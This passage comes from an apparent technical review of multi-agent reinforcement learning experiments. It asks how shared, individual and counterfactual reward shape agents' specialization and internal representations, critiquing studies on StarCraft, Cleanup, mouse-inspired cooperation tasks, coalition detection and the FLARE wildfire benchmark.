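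The evidence that D_act is higher under individual reward is weaker than the abstract's phrase "leans higher" might suggest. The difference is 0.16, and its 95% interval under the same assumption is about −0.3 to +0.6. Even if all three individually rewarded teams had scored higher than all three shared-reward teams, a rank test would have given a two-sided p-value of 0.1. If the true difference and spread match these estimates, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 15 runs per scheme. For now, the difference is a poor basis for inferring how a team was trained.

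D_act varies more between runs under shared reward, as theory predicts for the noisier scheme. But with three runs each, chance alone would produce a variance ratio at least this large about one time in six. The schemes' win rates also differ, so part of the gap in D_act could reflect skill or confidence instead of roles. Comparing teams with equal win rates, and reporting how confident their policies are, would help separate these possibilities.

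EffRank/n is hard to interpret for a different reason. A value near 0.3 means five agents use about 1.5 directions, half as many as three cleanly separated types would need. Masking removes more than half of the probe's above-chance accuracy but leaves EffRank/n almost unchanged, so EffRank/n hardly tracks role information in this experiment.

One possible explanation is that effective rank weights each direction by its strength, whereas a probe can also use weak directions. For five agents, a matrix with only two nonzero singular values, in the proportion 85 to 15, has an EffRank/n of 0.31. The strong direction could be activity that all five units share because they are in the same battle, while weaker directions encode their types. Losing the types would then barely change the effective rank. If this is right, the matching EffRank/n values under the two schemes add little evidence beyond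 the matching probe scores.

### The collapse that disappeared

The project's earlier workshop version, *Feedback Attribution Determines Representation Geometry*, made a stronger claim in its title and reported a stronger result. Its main experiment used Tribal Village, a grid world where agents forage, build and compete for resources. Averaged over three runs, individually rewarded teams had an EffRank/n of 0.22, a D_act of 0.12 and a probe accuracy of 0.92. Under shared reward, EffRank/n fell by more than half, probe accuracy fell to 0.37, which is near chance, and D_act fell to exactly zero. A mixed reward gave values in between, and the abstract described the overall pattern as a "dose-response" between the reward scheme and the geometry.

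In the July 2026 paper, Pais and Higgins compared competent policies in a version of Tribal Village with 48 agents and found no such collapse. The probe's accuracy was 0.82 under one reward scheme and 0.87 under the other. The new title, *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*, drops the claim that attribution determines geometry. The new abstract covers only the StarCraft results and doesn't explain why the collapse disappeared.

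The download page for the workshop version's trained networks, *rl-workshop-2026*, lists 12 agents in Tribal Village, not 48, trained for 4 million agent-steps, or about 330,000 steps per agent. According to the page, these teams failed a check against agents that do nothing or act at random, and the geometry is "not yet behavior-grounded". The page also lists a fall in probe accuracy from 0.75 to 0.50, which is smaller than the fall given in the workshop abstract, so even the size of the original effect is uncertain.

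The most likely explanation is that the first comparison measured how much the networks had learned. This is an inference, supported by a D_act of exactly zero. Agents in different places receive different observations, so if they all have identical action probabilities, the policy is probably ignoring its input. Skilled agents that shared a strategy would still react to their own surroundings.

The dose-response pattern doesn't rule out this explanation. The workshop teams' reward was

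rᵢ(α) = (1 − α) · rᵢ + α · (average reward of all agents)

with α at 0 for individual reward, 0.8 for the mixed scheme and 1 for shared reward. Applying this formula to the sum game from the previous section, with 12 agents picking at random, makes the noise from teammates 3.3 times the learning signal under shared reward, 0.8 times under the mixed scheme and zero under individual reward. If noise slows learning, the mixed teams should be partly trained when the shared-reward teams have learned almost nothing. Intermediate values would then appear even if the reward scheme had no effect on fully trained networks.

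In the later version, competent policies for the larger team of 48 agents do not show the collapse, which is further evidence that shared reward itself does not cause it. If spreading the reward across a team inevitably caused a collapse, it should be at least as severe with 48 agents, because the ratio of noise to signal under shared reward in the sum game doubles to 6.9 at that size.

The workshop version's StarCraft results had a similar problem, because the teams with more diverse behaviour rarely won. Teams of six units trained for 2 million steps won 25% of their battles under shared reward, with a D_act of 0.040, but only 1.7% under individual reward, with a D_act of 0.134.

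The download page also describes those D_act values as "mask-contaminated" and unfit to quote until recomputed. This presumably refers to action masks, which mark the actions a unit can't currently take, such as attacking an enemy that is out of range. A calculation that ignores the masks counts preferences among impossible actions as behaviour. Giving impossible actions a tiny probability can also distort the result. If one unit gives probability 0.5 to an attack that another can't make, and the second unit's probability is set to one in a million, that action alone adds 6.6 to the divergence. D_act would then largely measure which units are in range.

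### Comparing agents on the same observations

Even with the masks handled correctly, D_act compares agents that have different observations. Two units with the same network and role will act differently if only one has an enemy in front of it. System Neural Diversity avoids this problem. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average distance between agents' behaviour over a shared set of observations.

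That definition works well for agents with separate networks. Agents that share one network always score zero, because the same observation produces the same action probabilities. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) deals with this by attaching a description of each robot's capabilities to the same observation and comparing the outputs:

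d(i, j) = average over o of TV( π(· | o, cᵢ), π(· | o, cⱼ) )

Here cᵢ describes robot i's capabilities, and TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the two agents that spray with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.4. It can't exceed 1, so a single impossible action can't dominate the average as it can with KL divergence.

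The same method would suit the StarCraft teams. An experimenter could take recorded observations, alter only the unit type and measure how much the action probabilities change. Because the network is recurrent, the unit type would have to be altered throughout the observation history. Doing this under both reward schemes would show whether individual reward makes behaviour depend more on a unit's role, which the current D_act comparison cannot show.

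Designers can also set diversity directly. DiCo gives each agent's policy a common part and an individual part, then rescales the individual part to hold System Neural Diversity at a chosen value. *Optimizing Team Behavior* adds a controller that adjusts that value to raise the team's reward. In such a team, the diversity score depends more on the controller's setting than on the rule that divides the reward.

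### Roles under shared reward

Pais and Higgins partly based the compression hypothesis on reports that teams with shared reward adopt uniform strategies. Older experiments found the opposite in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only while agents keep a river clean. Agents earn reward for picking apples but not for cleaning, so an individually rewarded agent that cleans mostly benefits others. Sharing the reward from apples gives some agents a reason to clean.

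*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) divided six agents into teams of different sizes, with reward shared inside each team. When all six formed one team, they still took on separate roles, but too many became cleaners, with four usually cleaning and two picking apples. With two teams of three or three teams of two, two agents cleaned and four picked, and the population earned more.

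*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) varied the mixture more finely, using adjustable weights on each agent's own earnings, its team's and the whole population's. Only one team split into a cleaner and a picker when the team's earnings had a weight of 0.6, but two did when that weight was 0.8 and the agent's own earnings had the other 0.2. The population also earned more with this second mixture than under fully shared reward. The useful division of labour appeared between fully individual and fully shared reward, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more sharing means less specialization.

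*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) measured specialization by the entropy of each agent's policy, which is low when an agent chooses consistently. Entropy was lowest in teams of two. In teams of six, three agents cleaned, but they divided the river between them less clearly than the two cleaners in a team of four. Entropy is an imperfect measure of roles, because a team of identical agents that always pick apples would also score low. The 2022 study's counts of apples picked and cleaning actions are more convincing evidence of roles. All three papers describe only behaviour, so they do not show whether the agents' representations separated along with their roles.

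Whether specialization pays under shared reward also depends on how the team's reward combines the agents' work. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams in which every agent receives the same reward:

R = U( T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M) )

T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and U combines the task scores into the team's reward. Suppose two agents each choose one of two tasks. If T is the maximum and U is the minimum, the team earns 1 when the agents choose different tasks and 0 when they choose the same one, so specialization adds 1 to the reward. If T and U are both averages, the team earns 1/2 whatever the agents choose, so specialization adds nothing.

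Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for agents that can divide their effort freely. If concentrating a fixed amount of effort in fewer agents raises each task's score, and U rises with every score, a specialized team can outperform any uniform one. The exception is when every optimal uniform plan puts all the agents on a single task. If spreading the effort evenly never lowers a task's score, a specialized team can do no better than a uniform one.

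They also trained teams with either separate networks or one shared network in a navigation task with continuous movement. With the maximum for T and the minimum for U, teams with separate networks earned 0.21 ± 0.03 more reward than teams with a shared network over nine seeds. With the minimum for both, the difference was 0.0 ± 0.02. When the reward peaked only if all the agents went to the same goal, teams with separate networks tended to do slightly worse because their agents took longer to learn to behave alike. The reward was shared in every case, so a team whose agents behave alike may simply have learned the behavior its task rewards.

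Amir and colleagues also found independent evidence for taking the observation confound seriously. In the navigation task that favoured specialization, they gave the agents a sensor that detects nearby teammates and gradually extended its range, without changing the reward or the way the team shared its network. The advantage of separate networks shrank as the range grew, because agents with identical weights could now see each other and head for different goals. An experimenter who compared only the behaviour of the shared-network teams would therefore see distinct roles appear even though only the sensor's range had changed.

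In the bachelor's thesis *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ševčík (2026) compared seven reward functions, including a shared one, for a team of two knights and two archers fighting zombies. The functions led to distinct, repeatable styles of play, such as a tight mixed group or knights in front of archers. The game's unmodified reward also produced coordination, which Ševčík attributes to the structure of the task. Measures such as behavioural diversity were better indicators of a team's style than of its performance. The thesis shows that reward design affects behaviour, but it does not isolate the effect of choosing individual or shared reward, because the seven functions differ in more than who receives the credit.

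### Shared networks and language models

Pais and Higgins used one network for all five units, which can itself limit specialization. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play Cleanup and two other games under a shared team return. They froze the base model and trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. When each agent had its own adapter, some agents became cleaners and others ate apples, without being assigned those roles. When all agents shared one adapter, they drifted toward identical behaviour.

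Mao and Perrault attribute this to averaging. Experience from cleaning and experience from eating push the shared weights in different directions, so the combined update favours neither role. Their reward scheme was the same throughout, so attributing uniform behaviour to shared reward could be a mistake when the team also shares one network. This is less of a problem for the StarCraft units while their types are visible, because the network can learn a different response to each type. Once the types are masked, the same weights must control units that the network can distinguish only by indirect signs. A fair comparison would cross reward scheme with network sharing, as Pais and Higgins crossed reward scheme with observation.

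A larger language model did develop a division of labour when all agents shared the same weights and reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. Every token the agents generate receives the same advantage, which is calculated from the organization's total reward without estimating any agent's contribution.

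Over 200 training steps, the organizations changed how they divided their work. In 15 software-building environments, the share of hires in building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the shares in lead and verification roles rose by 11.5 and 13.5 points. Early in training, 71% of opening plans split the program into components for different agents to build, and by the end 36% did. Plans in which one agent owned the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Hiring shifted similarly on software benchmarks that were not part of the training.

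These specialists share the same weights and differ only in their inputs. The chief executive gives each one a job title and a description of its role, and each then builds up its own history of messages and work. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles may have been influenced by the imposed hierarchy and by human habits the model absorbed in its original training. They also penalized organizations for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed. If a probe recovered a specialist's role from the model's activity, the observation confound would apply again, because the role is written in the prompt. The results show that shared reward permits specialization at this scale. But Zarov and colleagues trained no organizations on individual reward, so the results don't show whether rewarding each agent for its own work would produce more specialization or less.

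## Experiments in which one agent's reward depends on another's

Pais and Higgins tested whether a network represents its own team's roles separately. A reward scheme could also affect how much each agent represents about its partner. In the private-state example, agent 1's critic needed its partner's state only when the partner's earnings counted toward agent 1's reward. In two experiments on pairs of agents, each agent represented more information about its partner when their rewards were linked. A third study presents a method for detecting linked groups from their internal activity. All three studies changed something else along with the reward, and in the third, that other change can explain the whole result.

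### Agents paid only for acting together

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained ten pairs of artificial agents on a task adapted from a mouse experiment. Each agent moves within its own half of an eight-by-eight grid divided by a barrier. It must visit a "nose-poke" tile and then a "water" tile, both of which move at random after each successful trial. Each agent's input contains the positions of both agents, both nose-poke tiles and its own water tile.

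Each agent has its own recurrent network of 256 units, which feeds both its actor and its critic. The agents trained with PPO in two phases of 16 million steps each. In the first phase, they earned individual reward:

R = 4 × (completed trials) − 0.1 × (other steps)

In the second phase, they earned mutual reward:

R = 4 × (synchronized trials) − 0.5 × (missed pokes) − 0.1 × (other steps)

A trial is synchronized if the two agents poke within two steps of each other. A poke that the partner doesn't match is a miss.

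To measure what a network represented, Jiang and colleagues first calculated how much of its activity the two agents' positions could explain together. They then shifted one agent's positions in time to break their match with the activity, and repeated the calculation. The drop is that agent's unique share of the variance. The partner's share was higher after the mutual phase than after the individual phase, and the agent's own share was lower (both p < 0.001). The paper gives the shares only as plots, with axes that end at 0.15 for the partner's share and 0.8 for the agent's own, so information about the partner remained a small part of the activity.

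The statistical test used 20 agents, but they came from ten pairs that had trained together, so they were not 20 independent cases. If all ten pairs changed in the same direction, the same test on pair averages would still give a p-value of 0.002.

The fall in information about the agent itself is harder to interpret, because synchronized agents move together, and that alone could produce some of the reported fall. Suppose a network's activity depends only on the agent's own position. If the two agents move independently, the agent's unique share is 1. If their positions have a correlation of 0.5, the partner's position alone can explain 0.5², or a quarter, of the activity, so the agent's unique share falls to 0.75 although the network hasn't changed. Correlated movement alone could not produce the rise in the partner's unique share, which would stay near zero at any correlation if the network's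 activity didn't depend on the partner.

The critic's prediction of future reward also changed. It rose around the agent's own poke in both phases, but at the partner's poke it rose only under mutual reward. That rise was large when the agent was one or two steps from its own nose-poke tile. At greater distances, the prediction was indistinguishable from the one under individual reward.

An accurate critic should behave this way. Under individual reward, the partner's poke doesn't affect the agent's earnings, but under mutual reward it lets an agent close enough to respond earn 4 points. The dependence on distance reflects the two-step rule, because if the agents had pooled their earnings from separate work, the partner's poke would have raised the agent's expected earnings at any distance.

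Under mutual reward, the agents also used information about their partner's position. They learned to pause or step back when the partner was far from its tile. When Jiang and colleagues removed the partner's position from the input of trained agents, the number of successful trials fell under mutual reward but not under individual reward. Agents trained without this input learned to collect water alone but never learned to cooperate.

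Jiang and colleagues tested which units mattered by setting the activity of selected units to zero. "Hold" units are active when the agent is near its tile and the partner is far from its own, while "proceed" units are active when both agents are close. Silencing either kind reduced the number of successful trials. Agents made 73% fewer pokes without proceed units, whereas those without hold units poked about as often as before but missed more. Silencing random units had little effect, even when those units accounted for as much of the variance as the hold or proceed units did.

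The result for hold units is more informative than the result for proceed units. Agents without hold units can still poke but choose worse moments, as one would expect if the network uses those units to take account of the partner. Proceed units respond to the agent's own distance as well as the partner's, so removing them may simply disable poking. Silencing units that track only the agent's own distance would be a useful control.

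The architecture can affect where this information is located. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that covers the same task, also describes agents with two attention heads, parts of a network that select which inputs to use. One head came to focus on the partner and the other on the environment, although the design did not assign these roles. An experiment comparing reward schemes therefore needs to keep the architecture the same.

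### What changed besides the credit

Mutual reward changed the task as well as how reward was attributed. In the first phase, an agent's best strategy is to poke as soon as it can. In the second, poking loses half a point if the partner is far away but can lead to 4 points if the partner is about to poke. The actor therefore needs information about its partner's position, regardless of what the critic has to predict. Because the actor and critic share a network, either could have caused the increase in partner information.

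The experiment also can't distinguish mutual reward from shared reward or difference rewards, because all three give the same reward for a job that needs both agents, as in the fire example.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of reward attribution by keeping the first phase's task, in which each agent can succeed alone, but giving each agent the average of the pair's rewards. The best behaviour would stay the same, but each critic would also have to predict the partner's rewards. If the share of network activity related to the partner still rose, the change in reward attribution would be the cause. Using separate networks for the actor and critic would let the experimenter see which of them had changed.

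The order of training is a second problem. Every agent trained under individual reward first, so by the end of the mutual phase the networks had trained for twice as long. Jiang and colleagues also penalized large recurrent weights, and the extra training gave this penalty more time to weaken connections that the task didn't need. They later added a stage in which agents worked with changing partners, and an agent that can't rely on one partner's habits has more reason to watch what its partner does. A comparison group could have trained for another 16 million steps under individual reward, or new agents could have started with mutual reward.

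The inputs are better controlled because the partner's position was available in both phases, which rules out the simplest form of the observation confound. But synchronized agents encounter different combinations of positions from agents working separately, so their representations still need to be compared on the same observations.

### The evidence from mice

Jiang and colleagues placed two thirsty mice on opposite sides of a transparent, perforated divider. After learning to poke for water individually, the mice trained for 30 daily sessions, during which the time window for simultaneous pokes shrank from 3 seconds to 0.75. The researchers compared three reward rules but reported recordings of brain activity for only one.

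| Reward rule | Pairs in behavioural comparison | Coordination | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual: both mice earn water only by poking together | 38 | Above chance in 76% of pairs | 17 pairs |
| Independent: each mouse earns water by poking alone | 10 | At chance | None reported |
| One-sided: the first mouse earns water alone, the second only by poking with the first | 10 | At chance | None reported |

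The behavioural comparison avoids one weakness of the agent experiment. Mice under independent reward continued for another 30 sessions after learning to poke, so extra practice alone doesn't explain why the pairs under mutual reward coordinated better. However, the comparison doesn't measure the animals' neural representations.

The recordings cover 12,798 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions. With an opaque divider, the fraction of neurons that tracked the partner's position fell by 76%, and the fraction that tracked the mouse's own position fell by 23%. The divider changed what the mice could see but not the reward rule, so the comparison measures the effect of observation. Jiang and colleagues also recorded some sessions before and early in coordination training, but used these to follow the neurons' responses to successful pokes.

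In the mutual pairs, the neurons represented the partner's position more strongly just before a successful poke than while the mouse was drinking. This supports the idea that the demands of the task matter, because the reward rule was the same at both moments but only the poke required coordination.

Recordings from the one-sided pairs would be especially useful because the second mouse's reward depends on its partner, but the partner has no reason to wait for it. If the second mouse's neurons represented the partner strongly even though coordination stayed at chance, that would suggest that reward dependence can shape representations without successful cooperation. In the closest test with artificial agents, one agent received random rewards while the other still needed synchronized pokes. The pair didn't learn to coordinate, and Jiang and colleagues report only the agents' behaviour, not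 their internal representations.

### A chaser and an explorer

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), put two agents with conflicting rewards in a ten-by-ten grid. The explorer earned reward for visiting new tiles. The chaser also earned some reward for exploring, but its main goal was to collide with the explorer, which reduced the explorer's reward. Each agent had its own 256-unit recurrent network and could see its partner only within a seven-by-seven area.

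Zhang and colleagues asked whether part of each network's activity rose and fell with part of the other's. Suppose X contains the first agent's activity, with one row per moment and one column per unit, and Y contains the second agent's activity at the same moments. After standardizing each column, they multiplied the two matrices and applied singular value decomposition:

C = XᵀY = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ

C measures how strongly each unit in one network varies with each unit in the other. The columns of W_X and W_Y are matched directions in the two networks' activity, and Δ lists how much the two networks vary together along each matched pair.

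For example, suppose each network has two units. The first unit in each tracks the distance between the agents, and the second tracks something that concerns only its own agent. After scaling, C might be

| | Agent 2, unit 1 | Agent 2, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, unit 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Agent 1, unit 2 | 0 | 0.05 |

The first pair of directions picks out the two distance units, with a strength of 0.90. The second pair has a strength of only 0.05, which could easily arise by chance. To test which directions were shared, Zhang and colleagues shifted one agent's activity relative to the other's by 10,000 random time lags. A direction counted as shared if both its strength and its correlation exceeded 97.5% of the shifted results. These directions form the shared subspace, and principal component analysis of the remaining activity gives the unique subspace.

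For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained "non-social" agents, which were still rewarded for exploring but not for collisions, and couldn't see each other. The social agents had significantly more shared directions than the non-social ones. A classifier could also identify collisions and the partner's movements from a social agent's activity, but not from a non-social agent's. The classifier result is weak evidence about the effect of reward, because an agent that can't see its partner has almost no information about it to represent.

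A further control separated the effect of seeing the partner from the effect of reward. Non-social agents had almost no shared directions, whether they had the same partial vision as the social agents or full vision of the partner. The full-vision result is more convincing because both networks receive both agents' positions at every step, whereas with partial vision, agents that don't pursue each other would seldom see their partner.

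The control works only if the non-social agents had vision during training. Otherwise their visual inputs would always have been zero, so the weights on those inputs would have received no learning signal, and Zhang and colleagues' penalty on large weights would have shrunk them toward zero. Turning vision on afterward would then have little effect, whatever the reward. If the agents trained with vision, this is stronger evidence than the Jiang study that linking rewards changes representations when the sensors stay the same. It still doesn't separate the effect of credit from that of behaviour, because the collision reward gives the chaser a reason to follow its partner.

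To test whether the shared activity mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed the top ten shared directions from the chaser's activity before it chose each action. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of variance in other directions had no significant effect on the chasing. This is good evidence that the chaser uses the shared activity. However, that activity probably includes the chaser's information about its partner's position, so the test doesn't show that synchrony between the networks has a function of its own.

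The partner's behaviour explained more of the chaser's activity than of the explorer's. The difference persisted when Zhang and colleagues changed the reward values, and they attribute it to the agents' roles. During training, information about the partner increased in social chasers and decreased in non-social ones. Social chasers with more of this information also had more collisions.

Zhang and colleagues found shared directions in three other settings. In one, both agents earned reward for interacting. In another, each agent could earn reward by taking its partner's coins, which reduced the partner's reward. The third was a more complex game of pursuit and gathering. Both cooperative and competitive tasks produced shared activity, so shared activity is not a sign of cooperation. Representing a partner is as useful to a critic when the partner reduces its agent's reward as when the partner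 increases it.

### From mutual information to a split

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, present a method for dividing a larger population into groups. They call a set of agents a coalition if the agents' internal activity is more closely related within the set than across its boundary. The definition doesn't use reward, messages or intent.

The first step is to record every agent's hidden activity over many episodes and estimate the mutual information between each pair of agents. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Berg and colleagues sampled eight units per agent, sorted each unit's activity into eight bins and averaged the mutual information over pairs of units. The estimates form a table, M, which also describes a network of agents whose links have different strengths. Suppose four agents give these values, in bits:

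| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The aim is to split the agents into two groups while losing as little mutual information as possible. Separating A and B from C and D cuts four links totalling 0.8 bits, compared with 2.0 bits for separating A and C from B and D, and 1.2 bits for isolating any one agent. With many agents there are too many possible splits to check, so Berg and colleagues use a standard approximation from graph theory.

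They add up each row of M to get an agent's total link strength and place the totals on the diagonal of a matrix D. They then calculate the normalized Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

Here I is the identity matrix. In the example every row adds up to 1.2, so L is I − M/1.2. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of L, the vectors that L only stretches or shrinks. The eigenvalue is the factor by which L stretches or shrinks an eigenvector. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and doesn't help to find the groups. The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue is called the Fiedler vector, after the mathematician Miroslav Fiedler.

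In the example, the Fiedler vector is (1, 1, −1, −1). For agent A, the corresponding row of M gives 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. Dividing by 1.2 gives 1/3, and subtracting this from 1 gives 2/3. The other agents give the same factor, so the eigenvalue is 2/3. The other two eigenvalues are both 5/3. The signs of the Fiedler vector split the agents into A and B (positive) and C and D (negative).

The last step is to check whether the split reflects real groups, because the method returns a split even when none exist. Berg and colleagues divide the average mutual information within groups by the average between groups. Here the ratio, R, is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If all six pairs had the same mutual information, every possible split would have an R of 1, and small errors in the estimates would determine which one the method returned. When R is high, researchers can repeat the procedure within each half to find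 smaller groups.

### Twelve agents and a swap

Berg and colleagues tested the method on 12 agents in three groups of four, each containing two pairs. Every agent had its own small feedforward network and chose one of four actions. Its reward was proportional to the fraction of its group that chose the most common action, with a bonus of 0.5 if it and its pair partner chose the same action. By episode 5,000, all four agents in each group chose the same action in more than 95% of episodes.

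After 20,000 episodes, the first split separated one group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Berg and colleagues also report that repeating the procedure recovered all six pairs in all five runs. But the misplaced agent should have ended up on the opposite side of the split from its partner, so it is hard to see how the procedure recovered that pair unless the second step used the true groups.

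In another version, two agents from different groups swapped groups at episode 10,000. Average reward dipped briefly and then recovered. By the end of training, each swapped agent shared more information with its new group than with its old one, and the method identified the new groups in all five runs. Berg and colleagues conclude that internal activity can show a reorganization that behaviour does not. But average reward is a crude measure of behaviour, and a record of which agents tended to choose the same action would probably have shown the swap too.

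As a negative control, Berg and colleagues trained 12 agents in three groups to behave alike within each group, without any link between agents. Each group had a fixed rule that turned an input into one of four actions, and each agent learned its group's rule separately from correct examples. Given the same inputs, agents in the same group agreed 98.4% of the time. Berg and colleagues then recorded the agents' activity while giving each one independent random inputs. R was 1.01, and the split isolated none of the groups, but clustering the agents by their behaviour on the same inputs recovered all three perfectly.

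Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that their method measures "genuine information-flow coupling". But when they repeated the measurement with the same inputs for every agent, the three groups appeared in the mutual information as well. These agents had never received a linked reward, so similar training and a shared input were enough to create the pattern.

### Linked reward or common input

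The 12 agents with linked rewards also shared some inputs. Each agent received an identifying number, a random target shared by its whole group and another target shared only with its pair partner. The agents couldn't observe one another or exchange messages. Once training stops, a feedforward network's activity depends only on its current input, so the activity of two agents can't share more information than their inputs do.

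Each target has four possible values. If all are equally likely and the targets are independent, agents in the same pair share 4 bits of input, other members of the same group share 2 bits, and agents in different groups share none. The method recovered this same hierarchy. The reward may have strengthened the pattern by training the networks to encode their targets more clearly. But agents could earn full reward by always choosing the same action, so the reward didn't require them to use the targets. Even untrained networks might show these groups, so they would be a useful baseline.

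The negative control doesn't help to separate the two explanations, because feedforward agents that receive independent inputs have independent activity however they were rewarded during training. The true mutual information is therefore zero for every pair. Estimates from 150 episodes and eight bins would still be positive, at about 0.24 bits if the activity filled all the bins. But they would be similar for all pairs, so the ratio was guaranteed to be near 1 apart from noise.

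| | Shared inputs during measurement | Independent inputs during measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Linked reward | Groups appear | Not reported, but no groups possible |
| No linked reward | Groups appear | No groups (R = 1.01) |

Groups appear in the table whenever the agents share inputs, whether or not their rewards are linked, so the experiments provide no evidence that the method detects a link between rewards. The swap has the same problem, because an agent that joins a new group also begins to receive that group's target. Its mutual information could change before it has learned anything from the new reward. Measuring the agents just after the swap, with training paused, would test this.

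Berg and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, without training it or giving it any reward. They wrote prompts about four people and treated the model's activity at each person's name as a separate agent. When the prompts described two teams, the split matched the teams in all five sets of 200 prompts, although R was only 1.086. When the prompts put all four people on one team, the split matched the same pairings in one of five sets.

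In other prompts, the stated teams conflicted with descriptions of who worked with whom. The split matched the stated teams in all five sets, and matched the described interactions only when the prompts omitted team labels. Total mutual information was similar in these conditions, so the split provided information that the total did not. However, the four "agents" were positions in one network reading one text, and that text specified the groups. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish direct interaction from common input, and they recommend the method for screening, not as a standalone detector of collusion.

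A direct test of reward coupling would keep the shared targets in both conditions and change only the reward. One set of agents would earn reward for matching their group's most common action, as before. Agents in the other set would each earn individual reward for choosing the action that corresponds to the target. An experimenter could compare runs in which both sets had learned to choose the same actions. A consistently higher R in the first set would be evidence that linked rewards affect the agents' activity beyond the effect of common input. Letting the agents see one another's earlier actions would make the test more realistic, because their activity could then be related through interaction as well as the targets.

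## Experiments with counterfactual credit

In theory, counterfactual credit helps a team mainly by removing the noise that teammates add to each agent's learning. Where it favours the same behaviour as shared reward, actors trained with either should represent much the same information. Several experiments have tested whether counterfactual credit improves team performance, but five searches of arXiv (for probing, linear probes, mechanistic interpretability, similarity between networks, and reward attribution combined with representations) found no study of the internal activity of agents trained with COMA, difference rewards or Shapley credit. The searches did not cover journals or the wider web, so a study may exist there.

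Counterfactual credit has had mixed effects on performance. A simulated firefighting team learned far more from exact counterfactuals than from shared reward, but it learned no more from a neural network's estimates of those counterfactuals than from shared reward. In a system that writes radiology reports, a simple form of counterfactual credit led to slightly worse reports. Much of the variation seems to come from how accurately each method calculates what would have happened otherwise.

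### Exact credit from a replayed fire

FLARE, the wildfire benchmark that Moghaddasi released in November 2026, simulates a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 actions, each combining a move with a way of suppressing the fire. All eight agents share one network, which receives a view of the fire near the agent, a coarse summary of the rest and the agent's type, but not its teammates' positions.

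To calculate a difference reward, the simulator runs each step again without the agent's suppression. Because fire spreads partly by chance, the two runs could differ even if the agent had done nothing useful. FLARE therefore saves the state of its random number generator along with the fire, and both runs use the same random draws. On 32 saved moments, independent draws made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. They also made 46.9% of the credits negative, as if the agents had helped the fire spread, while none were negative with the same draws.

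Moghaddasi trained eight teams under each of four schemes, for about 3 million agent steps per team, and tested them all on the same thirty new fires. The burn score is the average burning time per cell, up to a cap, so lower is better. The second column of scores comes from teams that trained under changed rules, in which ground crews had to carry water and firelines could also start from burned ground.

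| Scheme | Burn score, standard rules | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward for suppression near the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% | – |

The first three schemes differ only in the reward, so differences in their results are much easier to attribute to the reward than in most comparisons. The difference reward beat shared reward by 5.8 points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7) and won all eight pairs of runs that started from the same random seed. If the two schemes were equally good, the chance of either one winning all eight pairs would be 1 in 128. The local reward also gives each agent its own feedback, but it rewards duplicated work and work near the fire that saves nothing. It lost to the difference reward in all eight pairs too.

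Reduced noise may not explain the whole gain, because FLARE's difference reward measures an action's effect only one step ahead. A fireline, a strip of ground cleared of fuel, may stop the fire ten steps after an agent builds it. By then the line is present in both runs, so its builder gets no credit for the benefit, whereas shared reward does count it. The two schemes therefore favour somewhat different behaviour. On one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, ground crews trained on the difference reward attacked the edge of the fire with water straight away, which is the kind of action a one-step reward favours. The fire went out at step 69 with a burn score of 4.0%, compared with about 18% for the teams trained on shared reward and on the critic's credit. This example comes from one seed and is only an illustration, but any comparison of these teams' representations would have to allow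 for a difference in strategy.

### When a critic estimates the credit

In FLARE, replacing the replays with a critic like that of Foerster and colleagues eliminated the benefit to the team. This was partly because the actor limits its raw action scores to the range from −10 to 10, and the learning signal vanishes if every score falls outside that range. Four of the eight actors trained on the critic's credit had stopped learning for this reason by the end, and two of those four had settled on the same fixed action. Removing the limit didn't help, as the retrained teams scored 27.3% and all eight did worse than the matching teams with shared reward. Training the critic on replayed outcomes of untaken actions didn't help either.

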